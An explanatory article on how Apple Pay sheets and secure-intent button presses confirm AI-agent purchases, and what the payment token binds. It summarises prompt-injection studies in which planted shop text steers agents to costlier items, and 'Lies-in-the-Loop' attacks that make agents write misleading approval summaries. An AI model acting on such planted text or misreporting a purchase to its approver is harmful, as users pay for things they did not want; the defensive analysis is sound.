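# Wallet payment sheets and secure-intent buttons as confirmation for AI agent purchases

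## What does a purchase confirmation have to do when an AI agent is shopping?

In a purchase confirmation, a person approves a specific purchase before money moves. On most shopping sites, the person clicks a "buy" button and sometimes also provides a fingerprint, a face scan or a code from the bank. Digital wallets such as Apple Pay and Google Pay add a payment sheet, a panel that shows the payee, total and card. The wallet service, rather than the shopping app, draws this panel. Banks, card networks and phone makers designed these steps for people who do their own shopping.

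An AI agent undermines that design by searching, filling a cart and starting checkout on a person's behalf. The person may see nothing of the purchase until the confirmation, and the software that prepared the purchase may also be able to write the confirmation prompt and click to approve it. Wallets could help because they already ask for approval on a panel that the shopping app does not draw. On Apple devices, the button press that approves the payment also goes through protected hardware.

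### How a card payment travels

Suppose someone buys a $40 kettle from an online shop, using a card they have added to Apple Pay. Payment Expert's *The four-party card model* (2026) lists four parties to any card payment: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer (the bank behind the buyer's card) and the acquirer (the merchant's bank). Visa and Mastercard run the networks that connect the two banks. Many shops also hire a payment processor to handle the payment messages for them.

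The kettle shop never receives the buyer's real card number. When the buyer added the card to the phone, a token service provider generated a substitute card number, called the device account number. TechSpot notes that this number is unique to the device, so the same card has a different one on the buyer's watch. The phone keeps its number in the Secure Element, a certified chip that holds card credentials.

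Once the buyer approves, the chip computes a payment cryptogram, which Apple describes as a one-time code calculated from a secret key and a counter that goes up with every transaction. The card network, the issuer or both also have the key, so they can verify the code. Some card schemes add other values to the calculation. For purchases inside apps, these can include an anti-replay value from Apple's servers, a number that prevents an old message from being reused. A thief who steals device account numbers from the shop's database can't compute new cryptograms without the key, and can't reuse a stolen cryptogram because each one works for only one transaction.

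The Secure Element then encrypts the payment data for Apple, whose servers decrypt it, check the anti-replay value, re-encrypt it for this particular merchant and return it to the phone. The shop's app passes it on to the merchant, as Apple explains. The merchant sends it to the processor, which forwards it to the card network, and the network requests the real card number from the token service provider. The issuer validates the payment, checks that the account can cover it, and approves or declines it. The decision goes back through the acquirer to the merchant, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry security body.

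After these checks, the issuer has good evidence that a device with the right key took part and that the message is fresh. It has much less evidence about the kettle, because none of the inputs Apple names for the cryptogram describes the goods. If the buyer had wanted the $25 model, every check would still have passed. This hardly matters when the buyer picked the kettle, because the same person chooses and approves it.

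### What changes when an agent fills the cart

The designers of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google introduced in September 2025, start from the fact that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Visa's *The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes how a browser agent can take the human's place by taking screenshots, locating the buttons, and simulating a keyboard and mouse until it reaches the checkout. In Visa's mock-up, the agent then hands control back to the person, who types in the card details. That handover is already becoming outdated, because in November 2026 OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its agents pay, with a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

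Some wrong purchases happen without an attacker, because the request was vague or the agent made a mistake. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against attacks on agents, sorts a set of shopping requests by how much they leave open. "Please buy a smart watch for me" leaves nearly every choice to the agent. A request for a black Adidas T-shirt rated above 4.5 is narrower, but the agent still has to pick the shirt. Another request asks the agent to read an email from Alice and do whatever she wants, so the user has not even said whether a purchase is involved. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, a post on Google's developer forum, raises problems including agent "hallucinations" that lead to incorrect purchases.

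The other source of trouble is hostile text. A language model reads its user's instructions and the words on a web page as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably treat only the user's instructions as orders. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, someone plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent acts on it. Anyone can plant such text in an online shop by writing a review, without hacking the site.

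Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, measured how often this works. They built attacks into a working replica of an online shop, using only what a reviewer or seller could control, and tested two browser agents, each with two different models. Text planted in the shop's pages achieved the attacker's aim in 42 to 69 percent of runs. Attacks aimed at the user worked about half the time, yet the user's own task was visibly disrupted in fewer than a fifth of those runs. In the rest, the order went through and everything looked finished. Attacks that pushed a product from the category the user was already shopping in succeeded 71 to 79 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for an unrelated product, which a person would spot more easily.

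Those models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current, so the exact rates will have changed, though not obviously all downward. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks failed only because the agent got lost before it reached the planted text. When they started the agent directly at that text, one attack's success rate rose from 71 to 97 percent. A more competent agent reaches the planted text more reliably, though it may also be better at recognising the attack.

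The planted text can influence an agent without containing a command. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of slow, multi-step attacks, gives an agent a thrifty shopping task and adds sales talk to the search results and product pages, such as a line saying that athletes choose premium. In one run, the agent saw a T-shirt at $13.71 but bought one at $49.99, even though the user's instructions had not changed.

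Plain statements of fact may be even harder to defend against. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added a single claim about stock or product lineage to a listing. The agent then switched from the cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73 percent of trials on a model from the small Gemini line that AP2's sample agents use. The attack worked to some degree on all seventeen Google models they tried. Of two models from other companies, one switched only 1.2 percent of the time, which suggests that training can help, but a shopper cannot check which kind of model they have. Every signature on the resulting cart was valid, and the cart matched the listing. Louck and colleagues could not find a structural check that catches this attack, and their own defence flags the unexpected spending and asks the user.

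The person is the last check on a purchase, and that check works only if they see accurate details of the purchase. If the agent wrongly concludes that the cheaper kettle is out of stock, it will repeat the error in the summary it writes for approval. An agent under an attacker's control can also leave out the harmful detail. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes "Lies-in-the-Loop" attacks, in which an attacker pads the approval request to push the harmful detail out of view, or gets the agent to write a misleading summary. The paper proposes that, instead of relying on the agent's summary, the browser read the recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit and show them in its own frame, which the web page cannot alter.

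In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compared approval requests written by the agent with cards that separate, trusted code produced from the actual pending action. Attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time with the agent's text and 3 percent of the time with the cards. The approvers were simulated, though, and they compared the card with the task, which a tired person may not do. The result is best read as showing how much information the agent's wording can hide from a careful reader.

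### The right person and the right payment

Much of the security built into phones concerns authentication, which means establishing that the right person is there. NIST, the US standards agency, sorts the usual evidence into something you know, something you have and something you are, such as a passcode, a phone and a face. Authentication doesn't establish intent, because the right person may be holding the phone but not want to pay.

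A device's front camera can capture the owner's face while the owner is reading the news, so NIST's digital identity guidelines do not treat a captured face as necessarily showing intent. Where it does not, NIST requires an explicit step, such as tapping a software or physical button. This is meant to stop malware on the device from using the owner's credentials without the owner noticing.

What NIST calls authentication intent is too narrow for purchases in two respects. First, it covers only the intent to authenticate. Someone can press a button deliberately, knowing that it approves a payment, and still be mistaken about which payment. Second, NIST accepts a software button, which is reasonable for login guidelines, but an agent that operates a computer by simulating a mouse can click that button too, unless the device keeps it out of the agent's reach.

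### Four tests

A confirmation for agent purchases therefore has to do several jobs at once, and a design can do one of them superbly while failing at another. Four questions separate them:

- Who draws the screen?
- Who detects the approving action?
- Which details does cryptography bind to the payment?
- Does the person understand what the screen shows?

The 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows why it matters what draws the confirmation screen. According to *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), the signing interface displayed one transaction while the signers gave valid signatures to another. For agent purchases, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a "Trusted Surface" that obtains the user's consent and runs on ordinary deterministic code with no language model in it. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. A payment sheet looks promising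 by this standard, since a shopping app can only ask the operating system to present one. But because the sheet depends on the operating system, it is not a trusted display, which is a screen area that protected hardware or software draws so that even a compromised operating system cannot alter it.

A purchase confirmation has to detect an action that comes from the person, not the agent. If the agent can produce the approving signal, by typing "yes" in a chat or clicking a button on a page it controls, the approval adds no protection. Kodathala and colleagues say that taking over the agent must not be enough to produce the approval. A fingerprint or a physical press can meet this requirement, provided the signal reaches something the agent cannot imitate.

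The confirmation also has to tie the approval to the payment. European rules for online payments require dynamic linking, which means that the payer sees the amount and the payee, the authentication code is valid only for those two, and any change to either one invalidates it. A security target held by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, applies these rules to Apple Pay. A security target is the document that sets out the claims an evaluator will test. Amount and payee are a sensible minimum when a person has filled their own cart, but they seem too little when an agent has filled it. An agent could order the wrong size, or two refurbished items instead of one new one, from the right shop at the right total, and dynamic linking would not catch the mistake.

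Understanding is the hardest of the four because a chip cannot guarantee it. In the example of the thrifty shopper and the $49.99 T-shirt, an accurate sheet would show the shop's name and the $49.99 price. To refuse, the shopper would have to remember asking for something cheap. It would also help to know that a $13.71 shirt had been on offer, which only the agent saw. Kodathala and colleagues concede that, with their own design, a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully.

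### The sheet and the button are separate things

Apple Pay uses separate mechanisms to draw the confirmation and to detect the user's approval. They are easy to confuse because they appear together at every purchase. The payment sheet is a panel that the operating system presents at an app's request. Secure intent is Apple's name for a physical action, such as a double press of the side button, that reaches the Secure Enclave (a separate processor that also checks the user's face, fingerprint or passcode) without passing through the operating system.

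A payment sheet and a physical signal of intent could each exist without the other. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes another use of the physical signal, to finish pairing a fingerprint-reading keyboard with a Mac, which involves no payment or payment sheet. A wallet could also show a payment sheet and accept approval through an ordinary on-screen button.

Apple designed the physical link so that even software with full control of the operating system cannot fake the double press. This protection covers only the press itself. The user still relies on the interface to know when to press and what the press is for. If malware changed the total shown on the sheet from $400 to $40, the owner's double press would still reach the Secure Enclave as a genuine one.

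## How does an Apple device know that a person pressed the button?

An ordinary Apple Pay purchase on a Face ID phone requires a double press of the side button and a face or passcode that matches the owner's. Apple (2024), in its security target for the iPhone 15 Pro, calls this combination "user authorization" and makes the Secure Enclave responsible for it. The face or passcode is evidence of who is holding the phone. The phone cannot detect whether that person wants to pay, so the double press serves as evidence that they do.

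### The wire behind the button

When someone taps a screen, the operating system receives the tap and passes it to an app, so software that controls the operating system can fake taps. With secure intent, the button press travels over a physical link that bypasses the application processor, the main chip that runs the operating system and apps. Apple designed the link so that even software with root privileges (full administrative control) or inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) can't fake a press.

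The wire would be of little use if malware could tamper with the Secure Enclave itself. According to Apple's platform security guide (2026), the Secure Enclave has its own processor, which runs a separate small operating system, and a check at startup blocks any version of that system without a valid signature. The Secure Enclave shares the device's memory chips with the main processor, but a dedicated engine encrypts everything it stores there and attaches a tag that reveals any change. If a tag doesn't match, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. Malware in the kernel therefore should not be able to find a record of the button's state in memory and switch it to "pressed". Since the A11 chip, used in the iPhone X, the engine also detects attempts to replace current data in memory with an older valid copy.

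John Gruber inferred that Apple chose the side button because software can't fake a press that never passes through the operating system. He made this argument in *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices*, published on Daring Fireball in 2021, soon after Apple published its description. Face ID alone would approve a purchase as soon as the prompt appeared, since anyone who can read the prompt is already looking at the phone. An extra step on the screen would prevent that, but malware could tap it, because anything on the screen is only as secure as the operating system.

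Gruber's argument about malware applies at least as well to agents. Malware has to break into a device before it can simulate a tap, whereas the owner of a computer-operating agent deliberately gives it that ability.

The owner still relies on the interface to know what a double click is for, since the same gesture also brings up a card for paying in a shop when a Face ID iPhone is locked. An agent that can open a payment sheet cannot press the button, but it may be able to open the sheet when the owner is likely to press the button out of habit.

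### From the press to the payment code

If the buyer of the $40 kettle pays on a Face ID iPhone, they double-press the side button while the payment sheet is on the screen. This signals intent to the Secure Enclave, which also requires an identity check. The front camera captures the buyer's face, and the Secure Enclave compares it with the face the owner enrolled.

A payment needs a new check, even if the phone is already unlocked. The iPhone 15 Pro target requires this check within 60 seconds of the request to validate the payment, so an attacker can't use a face match from the morning to pay in the afternoon. Similarly, an Apple Watch can unlock a phone whose owner is wearing a mask, but that unlock can't approve a payment on the phone.

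Apple says the chance that a random person's face would match the owner's is less than one in a million, or one in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled a second appearance. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and masks raise it further in those cases.

The buyer can also choose the passcode at any time. The device offers it automatically after two failed face matches or three failed fingerprint matches, and requires it after five. A passcode is weaker evidence than a face match that a person, rather than software, approved the payment, because it is typed on the touchscreen. An agent that had learned the code and could simulate taps might be able to enter it. On the iPhone 15 Pro, entering the code would not complete the payment, because the target requires the double click whichever way the owner authenticates, so the button is more important than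 the face match for keeping an agent out.

The authorization then has to reach the Secure Element, the chip that holds the card credentials. The two chips have no direct connection. In the iPhone 15 Pro, the Secure Element connects to the controller for contactless payments, which connects to the application processor. Messages between the chips therefore need protection from software on the application processor.

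That protection comes from a pairing key, which both chips have held since the factory. Apple explains that the Secure Enclave generates this key from the Secure Element's unique identifier and its own UID key, a secret fused into the chip that Apple cannot read. The Secure Enclave sends the pairing key to a hardware security module, a protected device for handling keys, which injects it into the Secure Element. The two chips then use AES to encrypt and authenticate their messages, and they add anti-replay values so that a recorded authorization cannot be used again.

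Apple's security target for the second-generation iPhone SE (Apple, 2021) describes the exchange in more detail. The Secure Enclave first sent a challenge, a value that the Secure Element had to answer correctly. The Secure Element replied with a code that proved its identity and a challenge of its own. The Secure Enclave then sent the authorization details with a message authentication code, a short tag that it computed with a key derived from the pairing key. The Secure Element verified the tag before it processed the payment. Apple's current guide omits these steps, so the exact messages on a new iPhone may differ. In both descriptions, the exchange is meant to prevent software on the application processor from posing as either chip.

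Each authorization is also tied to a number called the Authorization Random value. The Secure Enclave generates this number when the owner first adds a card and delivers it to the Secure Element using the pairing key. The number stays the same across purchases for as long as Apple Pay stays on. In the 2021 description, the Secure Element checks the authorization against its own copy of the number before it retrieves any payment data.

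The number is mainly used to disable cards. When the owner turns off the passcode, signs out of iCloud or erases the phone, the operating system instructs the Secure Enclave to mark its copy as invalid. The Secure Enclave can then no longer authorize payments with existing cards, so they stop working. The Secure Element marks all earlier cards as terminated if it later receives a new value. Malware in control of the operating system could presumably disable the cards in the same way, but this would not let it spend from them.

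Once the Secure Element has a valid authorization, a small program inside it computes the payment cryptogram. Some card schemes include the result of the user check in that calculation, so the issuer can tell that the device verified its user. Apple doesn't list the button press itself as an input, so the issuer has to rely on the Secure Element's rule that no payment data leaves the device without authorization from the Secure Enclave, except for transit payments that the owner has set to skip that authorization.

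The authorization contains little about the purchase. Apple says it covers the type of authentication and whether the transaction is contactless or within an app. The Secure Element receives the amount and the payee with the transaction data, and the person relies on the payment sheet to show them correctly.

### What counts as a press on each device

A buyer may finish a purchase with a fingerprint if it started on a laptop, or with a button press if it started on a phone. The table combines the signals of intent that Apple lists with the identity checks for each kind of device.

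| Device | Identity check | Signal of intent |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone or iPad with Face ID | Face or passcode | Double press of the side button |
| iPhone or iPad with Touch ID | Fingerprint or passcode | The fingerprint scan |
| Mac with Touch ID | Fingerprint or password | The fingerprint scan |
| Apple Watch | Earlier unlocking of the watch | Double press of the side button |
| Vision Pro | Iris or passcode | Double press of the top button |

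Apple says the physical link exists on every iPhone since the iPhone X, every iPad since the fourth-generation iPad Air, every Mac with Apple's own processors, every Apple Watch since Series 1, and Vision Pro. Some older MacBooks with Apple's T2 security chip have a similar mechanism.

On Touch ID devices, one touch provides both kinds of evidence, which is convenient but makes accidental approval easier. On Daring Fireball, Gruber described scam apps that produced a surprise purchase prompt on phones with the fingerprint sensor in the home button. A user who reached for the button to escape the app could approve the purchase just by resting a finger on it. An agent could cause the same accident without a scam if it reached the checkout and a payment sheet appeared while the owner was doing something else. The double press on a Face ID phone makes that mistake less likely, though not impossible.

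Apple's documents are inconsistent about what a Touch ID iPhone requires. The 2021 target for the iPhone SE requires a fingerprint or passcode and a double click of the side button. Apple (2023) drops the double click in the target for the next iPhone SE and mentions only a physical gesture communicated directly to the Secure Enclave. The older wording was probably a mistake, since Gruber noted in the same year that only Face ID devices needed the double press. The newer wording also helps answer whether iPhones with a home button had the direct link at all, which Gruber could not settle.

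It's less clear what happens when the owner of a Touch ID phone types the passcode. The owner doesn't scan a fingerprint, and Apple's page on secure intent doesn't mention another press that replaces the scan. The 2023 target includes a physical gesture in every authorization, so there may be one, but Apple doesn't identify it there. If the passcode alone were enough, an agent that knew it could authorize a purchase much more easily on such a phone than on one with Face ID.

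Unlike Touch ID, the Apple Watch collects evidence of identity and intent at different times. The owner unlocks the watch once, and it stays unlocked until it leaves the wrist. A payment requires no new passcode or scan, so the double press is the only confirmation the owner gives at that moment. Apple says in its guide to the components of Apple Pay that the signal of intent goes directly to the Secure Element, or to the Secure Enclave where there is one, without passing through the application processor. As on a phone, an agent can't produce that press. The weakness is that the owner may press out of habit, because paying doesn't require looking at the watch for a face match or reaching for a sensor.

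Apple's description fits desktop Macs least well. A MacBook has a built-in fingerprint sensor, but the owner of a Mac mini or an iMac uses a separate Magic Keyboard with Touch ID, often wirelessly. Gruber first assumed that this keyboard had its own Secure Enclave, but corrected the post in June 2021 to say that it doesn't. Gruber also pointed out that a wireless keyboard clearly has no physical link to the Secure Enclave in the Mac. On a desktop Mac, the wire to the Secure Enclave runs from the computer's power button, which the owner double-presses to finish pairing the keyboard. After that, the security of each fingerprint approval depends on the pairing rather than on a wire.

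This matters for agents because many of them work in a browser on a computer, and a Mac is more open than a phone. Apple says its other systems allow only signed and trusted code to run, while macOS is designed to run any code. A desktop Mac therefore has both the loosest control over software and the least direct path for the approving signal. Apple's argument from a physical link thus covers a MacBook or an iPhone better than a Mac mini, though this doesn't show that anyone can forge a fingerprint approval from a Magic Keyboard.

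Apple's Vision Pro headset is closer to the iPhone. According to its security target (Apple, 2025), Optic ID checks the user's iris and tracks their gaze to confirm attention, and the headset locks when the user takes it off. Its contactless payment controller has no antenna, so Vision Pro can make payments only in apps and on websites, which is also where agents shop.

Some people can't press a side button twice in quick succession, and the security of any substitute depends on where the signal starts. If an on-screen control such as AssistiveTouch, the iPhone's floating menu for people who have trouble with buttons, replaced the double click, the approval would again pass through the operating system. Gruber's objection to an on-screen tap would then apply in full, and security would depend more on the face match. Under the security target for the iPhone 15 Pro, only the double click counts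 as a signal of intent, so the target's assurances would not cover such a substitute.

### What the evaluators covered

Most of the evidence so far is Apple's own description of its design. Outside laboratories have examined part of that design because European payment law requires banks to authenticate customers strongly, and Apple has to show that Apple Pay lets them do so. The laboratories follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations, and national agencies such as ANSSI then certify the result.

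Apple lists 22 such evaluations of Apple Pay, certified between January 2022 and October 2025. The iPhone SE with the 2021 target was among the first. All 22 have the assurance level EAL2+, and EAL2 is the second lowest of seven levels. At this level, evaluators work from a specification of the product's functions and interfaces and a basic description of its architecture, test a sample of the functions and look for vulnerabilities. The plus sign means there are extra requirements, which usually include a fuller specification and a systematic process for fixing flaws. In its targets, Apple justifies EAL2 as appropriate to the attacks that Apple Pay faces.

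The iPhone 15 Pro security target treats user intent as an asset that the product must protect from tampering. It defines this asset as a device state that results from the user's physical interaction. This definition is sensible for engineers because a laboratory can test a device state, but it means that "intent" in the certificate amounts to a double click in the right circumstances.

Two of the target's seven threats involve this asset. In a "silent transaction", an attacker changes the device's behaviour so that it pays without the owner's knowledge. In an authentication bypass, the attacker pays without the required face or passcode check. The main defence against both is the rule that no payment data goes to the Secure Element without a double click and a fresh identity check. For silent transactions, Apple also relies on the card issuer to provide accurate statements, so that the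 owner can spot a fraudulent payment afterwards. This is reasonable for fraud in general, but it doesn't help a confirmation meant to prevent the payment.

The evaluated product includes the Secure Enclave, the Wallet app, the Safari browser, the touchscreen and the software that draws the iPhone's interface. It leaves out the kernel and the Secure Element. The Secure Element has its own certificates, under the Common Criteria and from EMVCo, a body that the card networks own, so the kernel is the more serious omission. Apple's strongest claim about secure intent is that malware in the kernel cannot fake a press, and an evaluation at a low assurance level that excludes the kernel gives that claim little direct support. The claim may well be true, since it follows from the physical link if Apple built the link as described.

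The certificates also apply to particular versions. ANSSI's *Strong Customer Authentication for Apple Pay on iPhone 16 Pro* (2025) covers that phone with one build of iOS 18.4 and is valid until October 2030. By January 2026, Apple's security guide described iOS 26.1. But the approach has changed little between models. sec-certs' *Strong Customer Authentication for Apple Pay on iPhone 16 Pro*, an entry in a database of security certificates, lists the same seven threat names as the security target for the iPhone 15 Pro.

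None of the seven describes an owner who really approves a payment, but for something they didn't want. The closest is a "corrupted transaction", in which an attacker changes the amount or the recipient. An agent that picks the wrong kettle changes neither. Apple's (2025) guidance for the certified iPhone 16 Pro makes users responsible for ensuring that they authorize all Apple Pay activity on their device. The agent's owner would meet that condition by double-pressing the button, even after misreading the sheet.

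## What does the Apple Pay sheet show, and what is fixed once the user confirms?

Suppose an agent is buying running shoes for its owner, who asked for size 10 and home delivery. The shoes cost $76.00 and delivery costs $8.20, for a total of $84.20. The agent has filled the cart in the shop's iPhone app, and the Apple Pay sheet is on the screen. If the owner double-presses the side button, some details of the order become very hard to change without invalidating the payment, but others, including the size, remain as easy to change as before.

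### Who writes what on the sheet

Before the sheet appears, the shop's app checks with iOS whether the phone supports Apple Pay and has a card the shop can accept. The app then creates a payment request that lists each item with a label and price, followed by the total, the currency and any delivery options. The request also specifies which personal details the shop needs, such as a delivery address. The app then has iOS present the sheet, as Apple describes, and the owner can choose a card there and supply any missing information.

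iOS has the owner's cards and saved addresses, but everything it can display about the purchase comes from the shop. The shop could label a line "Trail shoe, size 10", or it could just write "Subtotal". 9to5Mac, a news site about Apple products, notes that merchants control what appears on the sheet, depending on what they need to complete the order. A shop doesn't need the sheet to show the size, because the size is already in the cart.

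The shop supplies the payee name shown on the Apple Pay sheet. The last line of the payment request is the total, and its label is normally the name of the business. Apple prepares the payment for a Merchant ID, an identifier that the merchant has registered. The user doesn't see this ID, but that doesn't matter as long as the label accurately names the business behind it.

Apple designed the sheet to be quick. Its design guidance recommends a customized sheet that lets people "promptly authorize payment", and Apple (2025) promotes the service to payment platforms as a quick way for buyers to provide payment, shipping and contact information. Speed suits a buyer who has just chosen the item, but when an agent has chosen it, the sheet may be the first description of the purchase that the owner reads.

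A website can also update the data on the sheet after the owner has started using it, according to Peach Payments, a payment company. Shops need this to add the right delivery charge, so the total the owner confirms may differ from the one the sheet first showed. Before the owner confirms, the app receives only the city, state and postal code of the delivery address, which is enough to calculate the delivery charge. It gets the full address afterwards.

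### What Apple checks about the shop

Apple checks the merchant's identity. The permission attached to an app, called an entitlement, specifies which Merchant IDs the app can use, so the shoe shop's app can't request a payment under a bookshop's Merchant ID.

To use Apple Pay on a website, a merchant registers its domain with Apple, which validates the domain name and issues a TLS client certificate that the site's server uses to prove its identity to Apple. The site must use an encrypted HTTPS connection and obtain a new merchant session, a piece of data signed by Apple, for each payment. The signature must be verified before the page can check whether the user has a device that supports Apple Pay and an active card. Apple reveals nothing else at that stage, and the user can turn off these checks in Safari's privacy settings.

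These checks make it hard for a fake page to use a real shop's registration. They protect much less against a dishonest shop with its own registration, and not at all against an agent making a bad choice at an honest shop. Wang and colleagues, for example, planted their attacks in the product pages and reviews of a working shop, which would have passed every check.

Apple also cannot easily check the goods. It says the transaction information it retains is anonymous, such as an approximate amount, and never includes what the user is buying. This protects the buyer's privacy, but Apple then has no record to compare with what the owner asked the agent to find.

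### What iOS 27 changed on the screen

In June, Apple (2026) announced a new design for online and in-app checkout, due that autumn. Most of the changes affect how buyers choose a card. According to Apple, buyers can swipe to switch cards and see each card's rewards, balance and pay-later options. Miller (2026), in *Apple Pay is getting even better with four new features*, adds that tapping a card opens a grid of all the buyer's cards. The previous version, iOS 26, already showed a picture of the buyer's default card on the Apple Pay button in apps, so the buyer can see which card is ready before the sheet opens.

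The layout of the other details matters more for a confirmation step. The new sheet shows more information at once and marks the shipping method, shipping address and billing address with colourful icons. In the September 2026 article *iOS 27 gives Apple Pay its best upgrade in years with redesign*, Christoffel complains that the old sheet was hard to read at a glance. Christoffel had never got used to changing cards on it and kept opening the address screen by mistake. According to 9to5Mac, other people often tapped the wrong thing too.

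Christoffel concludes that buyers can now check the details and double-click, confident that there are no mistakes. That is one reviewer's impression, and it can be true only of details the sheet shows. After the redesign, the owner of the shoe-buying agent is more likely to notice a wrong address, but a wrong size is no easier to notice unless the shop has put the size in a label. Apple's description of the redesign mentions no new field for the goods.

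### From the press to the shop

When the owner confirms, the app requests a nonce from Apple's servers, a value that prevents the payment from being replayed. The nonce goes to the Secure Element with other transaction data. Apple's 2021 security target for the iPhone SE lists the amount among these data. Newer documents omit that detail, but the amount is still in the package that reaches the merchant after Apple's servers check the nonce and re-encrypt the data for that merchant.

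Apple's *Payment token format reference* lists the contents of this package, called a payment token. The encrypted part contains the device account number, an expiry date, the currency, the amount, the payment cryptogram and sometimes the cardholder's name. The unencrypted part contains a transaction identifier that the phone generated, the information needed for decryption and an optional hash called applicationData. The format has no field for an item, a size, a quantity or a delivery address.

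It has no field for the payee's name either, at least in an ordinary payment to one merchant. Encryption ties the payment to the shop. In most regions, the token includes a one-time public key, which the shop combines with its own private key to recover the key that unlocks the data. Some regions use RSA instead, to the same effect. Another business that obtained the token could not decrypt the data without the shop's private key.

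Apple tells merchants to run several checks before charging the card. The merchant verifies that the signature traces to Apple's root certificate and matches the encrypted data, the transaction identifier and the hash. It confirms that it has not already processed a payment with the same identifier. It then compares the currency, amount and hash with its own records, and ignores the transaction if any of them does not match.

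One of these checks limits how long an agent could hold a confirmation before using it. Apple warns that a token may be a replay if its signing time and the transaction time differ by more than five minutes. An agent that got the owner's approval at noon would therefore have trouble using the token at midnight, if the merchant checks the signing time.

The shop may not run these checks itself. Adyen, a payment processor, requires shops that do not comply with PCI, the card industry's data security standard, to let Adyen decrypt the token. The processor then has the signed amount and the shop has the full order, so someone still has to match the two to confirm that the payment belongs to the right order.

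### The rule that connects the payment to the screen

Apple's July 2025 security target for the third-generation iPhone SE requires that, in online payments, the card, amount and payee sent from the evaluated part of the phone be the ones it displayed when it asked the user to authenticate. The phone must also display these details before the user shows intent to pay, and protect them from corruption on their way to the Secure Element. If the Secure Element received different details from those on the screen, the checks after the press would be of little use to the owner.

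This rule's timing is useful when the sheet changes while it is open. If the shop adds a delivery charge and the total rises from $76.00 to $84.20, the payment must use the total shown when the authentication prompt appears, though the owner may still have the earlier figure in mind.

The rule supports dynamic linking, which Apple's target breaks down into four properties that must hold for online payments:

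- The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the payment provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The phone shows the details, authenticates the user and protects the data it sends. Apple's servers and the card issuer (or a company acting for it) are responsible for rejecting a payment that no longer matches those details, and the security target places them outside the evaluated product. The *Certification Report* (2026) from CCN, Spain's certification body, covers this phone, which Applus Laboratories evaluated. The certificate therefore supports the phone's part in dynamic linking much more directly than the part played by the servers and the issuer.

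Apple explains the bank's role only briefly. According to the target, the issuer verifies the link to the amount and payee, and the payment fails if they don't match. But Apple does not name the amount as an input to the payment cryptogram. Its list of inputs is incomplete, so the amount may be one of them in some schemes. Apple's documents clearly show how a merchant or processor can detect a changed amount, but not how an issuer would detect one if the merchant skipped the check.

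### A genuine press under a false screen

The direct hardware path protects the gesture that approves the payment, but iOS draws the sheet. In the 2025 target, the Springboard component handles the iOS user interface and the Wallet app governs the payment, and both run on the application processor.

The target describes the user's authorization as an attribute of the payment data that is either "yes" or "no". It becomes "yes" after the gesture and the identity check, and the phone can then send the data to the Secure Element. This "yes" applies to the details prepared by the software on the application processor. The Secure Enclave doesn't verify that the owner saw those same details on the screen.

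Malware with full control of iOS could show false details while the button press remained genuine, though this is an inference from the design and Apple does not describe such an attack. The owner might see $84.20 and the name of the shoe shop while the Secure Element received $842.00 and the Merchant ID of the attacker's accomplice. Apple's servers would find a valid nonce and encrypt the payment for the accomplice. The accomplice's check of the amount would succeed because the accomplice expected $842.00. None of these later checks involves the display, so they would not detect that the malware had broken the rule about displayed details.

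The evaluation offers limited reassurance here because it excludes the graphics processor and the kernel. Apple considers the graphics processor irrelevant to the security functions.

Apple Cash, a service for sending money between people, has an extra safeguard that would not help much either. Its server receives a quote for the transfer before the user approves it, and refuses the transfer if the final data don't match the quote. This catches a change made between the two messages, but if malware had put a false recipient in both and shown the intended one on the screen, the messages would still match.

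A shopping agent normally has far less power than this malware. An agent that operates an iPhone app by reading the screen and simulating taps can't redraw the payment sheet, because iOS controls it. But the agent can put the wrong item in the cart, which changes what the shop writes on the sheet. On an uncompromised phone, the owner therefore has more reason to worry about an accurate sheet for the wrong order than about a forged sheet.

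### Four changes to the shoe order

The owner can catch a change made before they press the button only if it appears on the sheet. The effect of a change made afterwards depends on what the payment token and the later checks cover.

| Change | Before the press | After the press |
|---|---|---|
| The total rises to $94.20 | The sheet shows $94.20 | The token still contains $84.20, so the amount check fails |
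| A different shop becomes the payee | The sheet shows the label that shop supplied | The other shop can't decrypt the token |
| The size changes from 10 to 9 | The owner sees it only if the shop put the size in a label | The standard checks miss it |
| The delivery address changes | The owner sees it if the shop requests the address through the sheet | The standard checks miss it |

The amount check works well against software errors and messages altered in transit. It also stops a dishonest buyer from paying less than the price, a fraud that Apple's target mentions. It protects less well against a dishonest shop, because the shop may be the one running the check. A processor that decrypts the token can detect this fraud more reliably, because it can compare the signed amount with the amount the shop is trying to charge.

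Even a perfect check of the total would miss changes that leave the total the same. If the shop cut the price of the shoes to $66.00 and added a $10.00 cleaning kit, the order would still come to $84.20. The sheet might list the kit separately, but the token contains only the total.

The payee is better protected because another shop lacks the key, so the protection doesn't depend on that shop running a check. But the payee is the business that takes the payment, which is not always the one that supplies the goods. If an independent seller supplies the shoes through a marketplace that takes the payment, the order could move to another seller without changing the payee. And if the agent is lured to a dubious shop before the user confirms, the encryption protects the payment to that shop just as well.

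Since iOS 16, a single Apple Pay sheet can specify an amount for each merchant in a purchase, such as the airline, car rental company and hotel for a trip. The payment token then contains a merchant identifier, an authorized amount and a separate cryptogram for each merchant. An agent booking a whole trip could therefore get one approval that fixes how much each company receives, but that approval would not protect the type of hotel room any better than it protects the size of the shoes.

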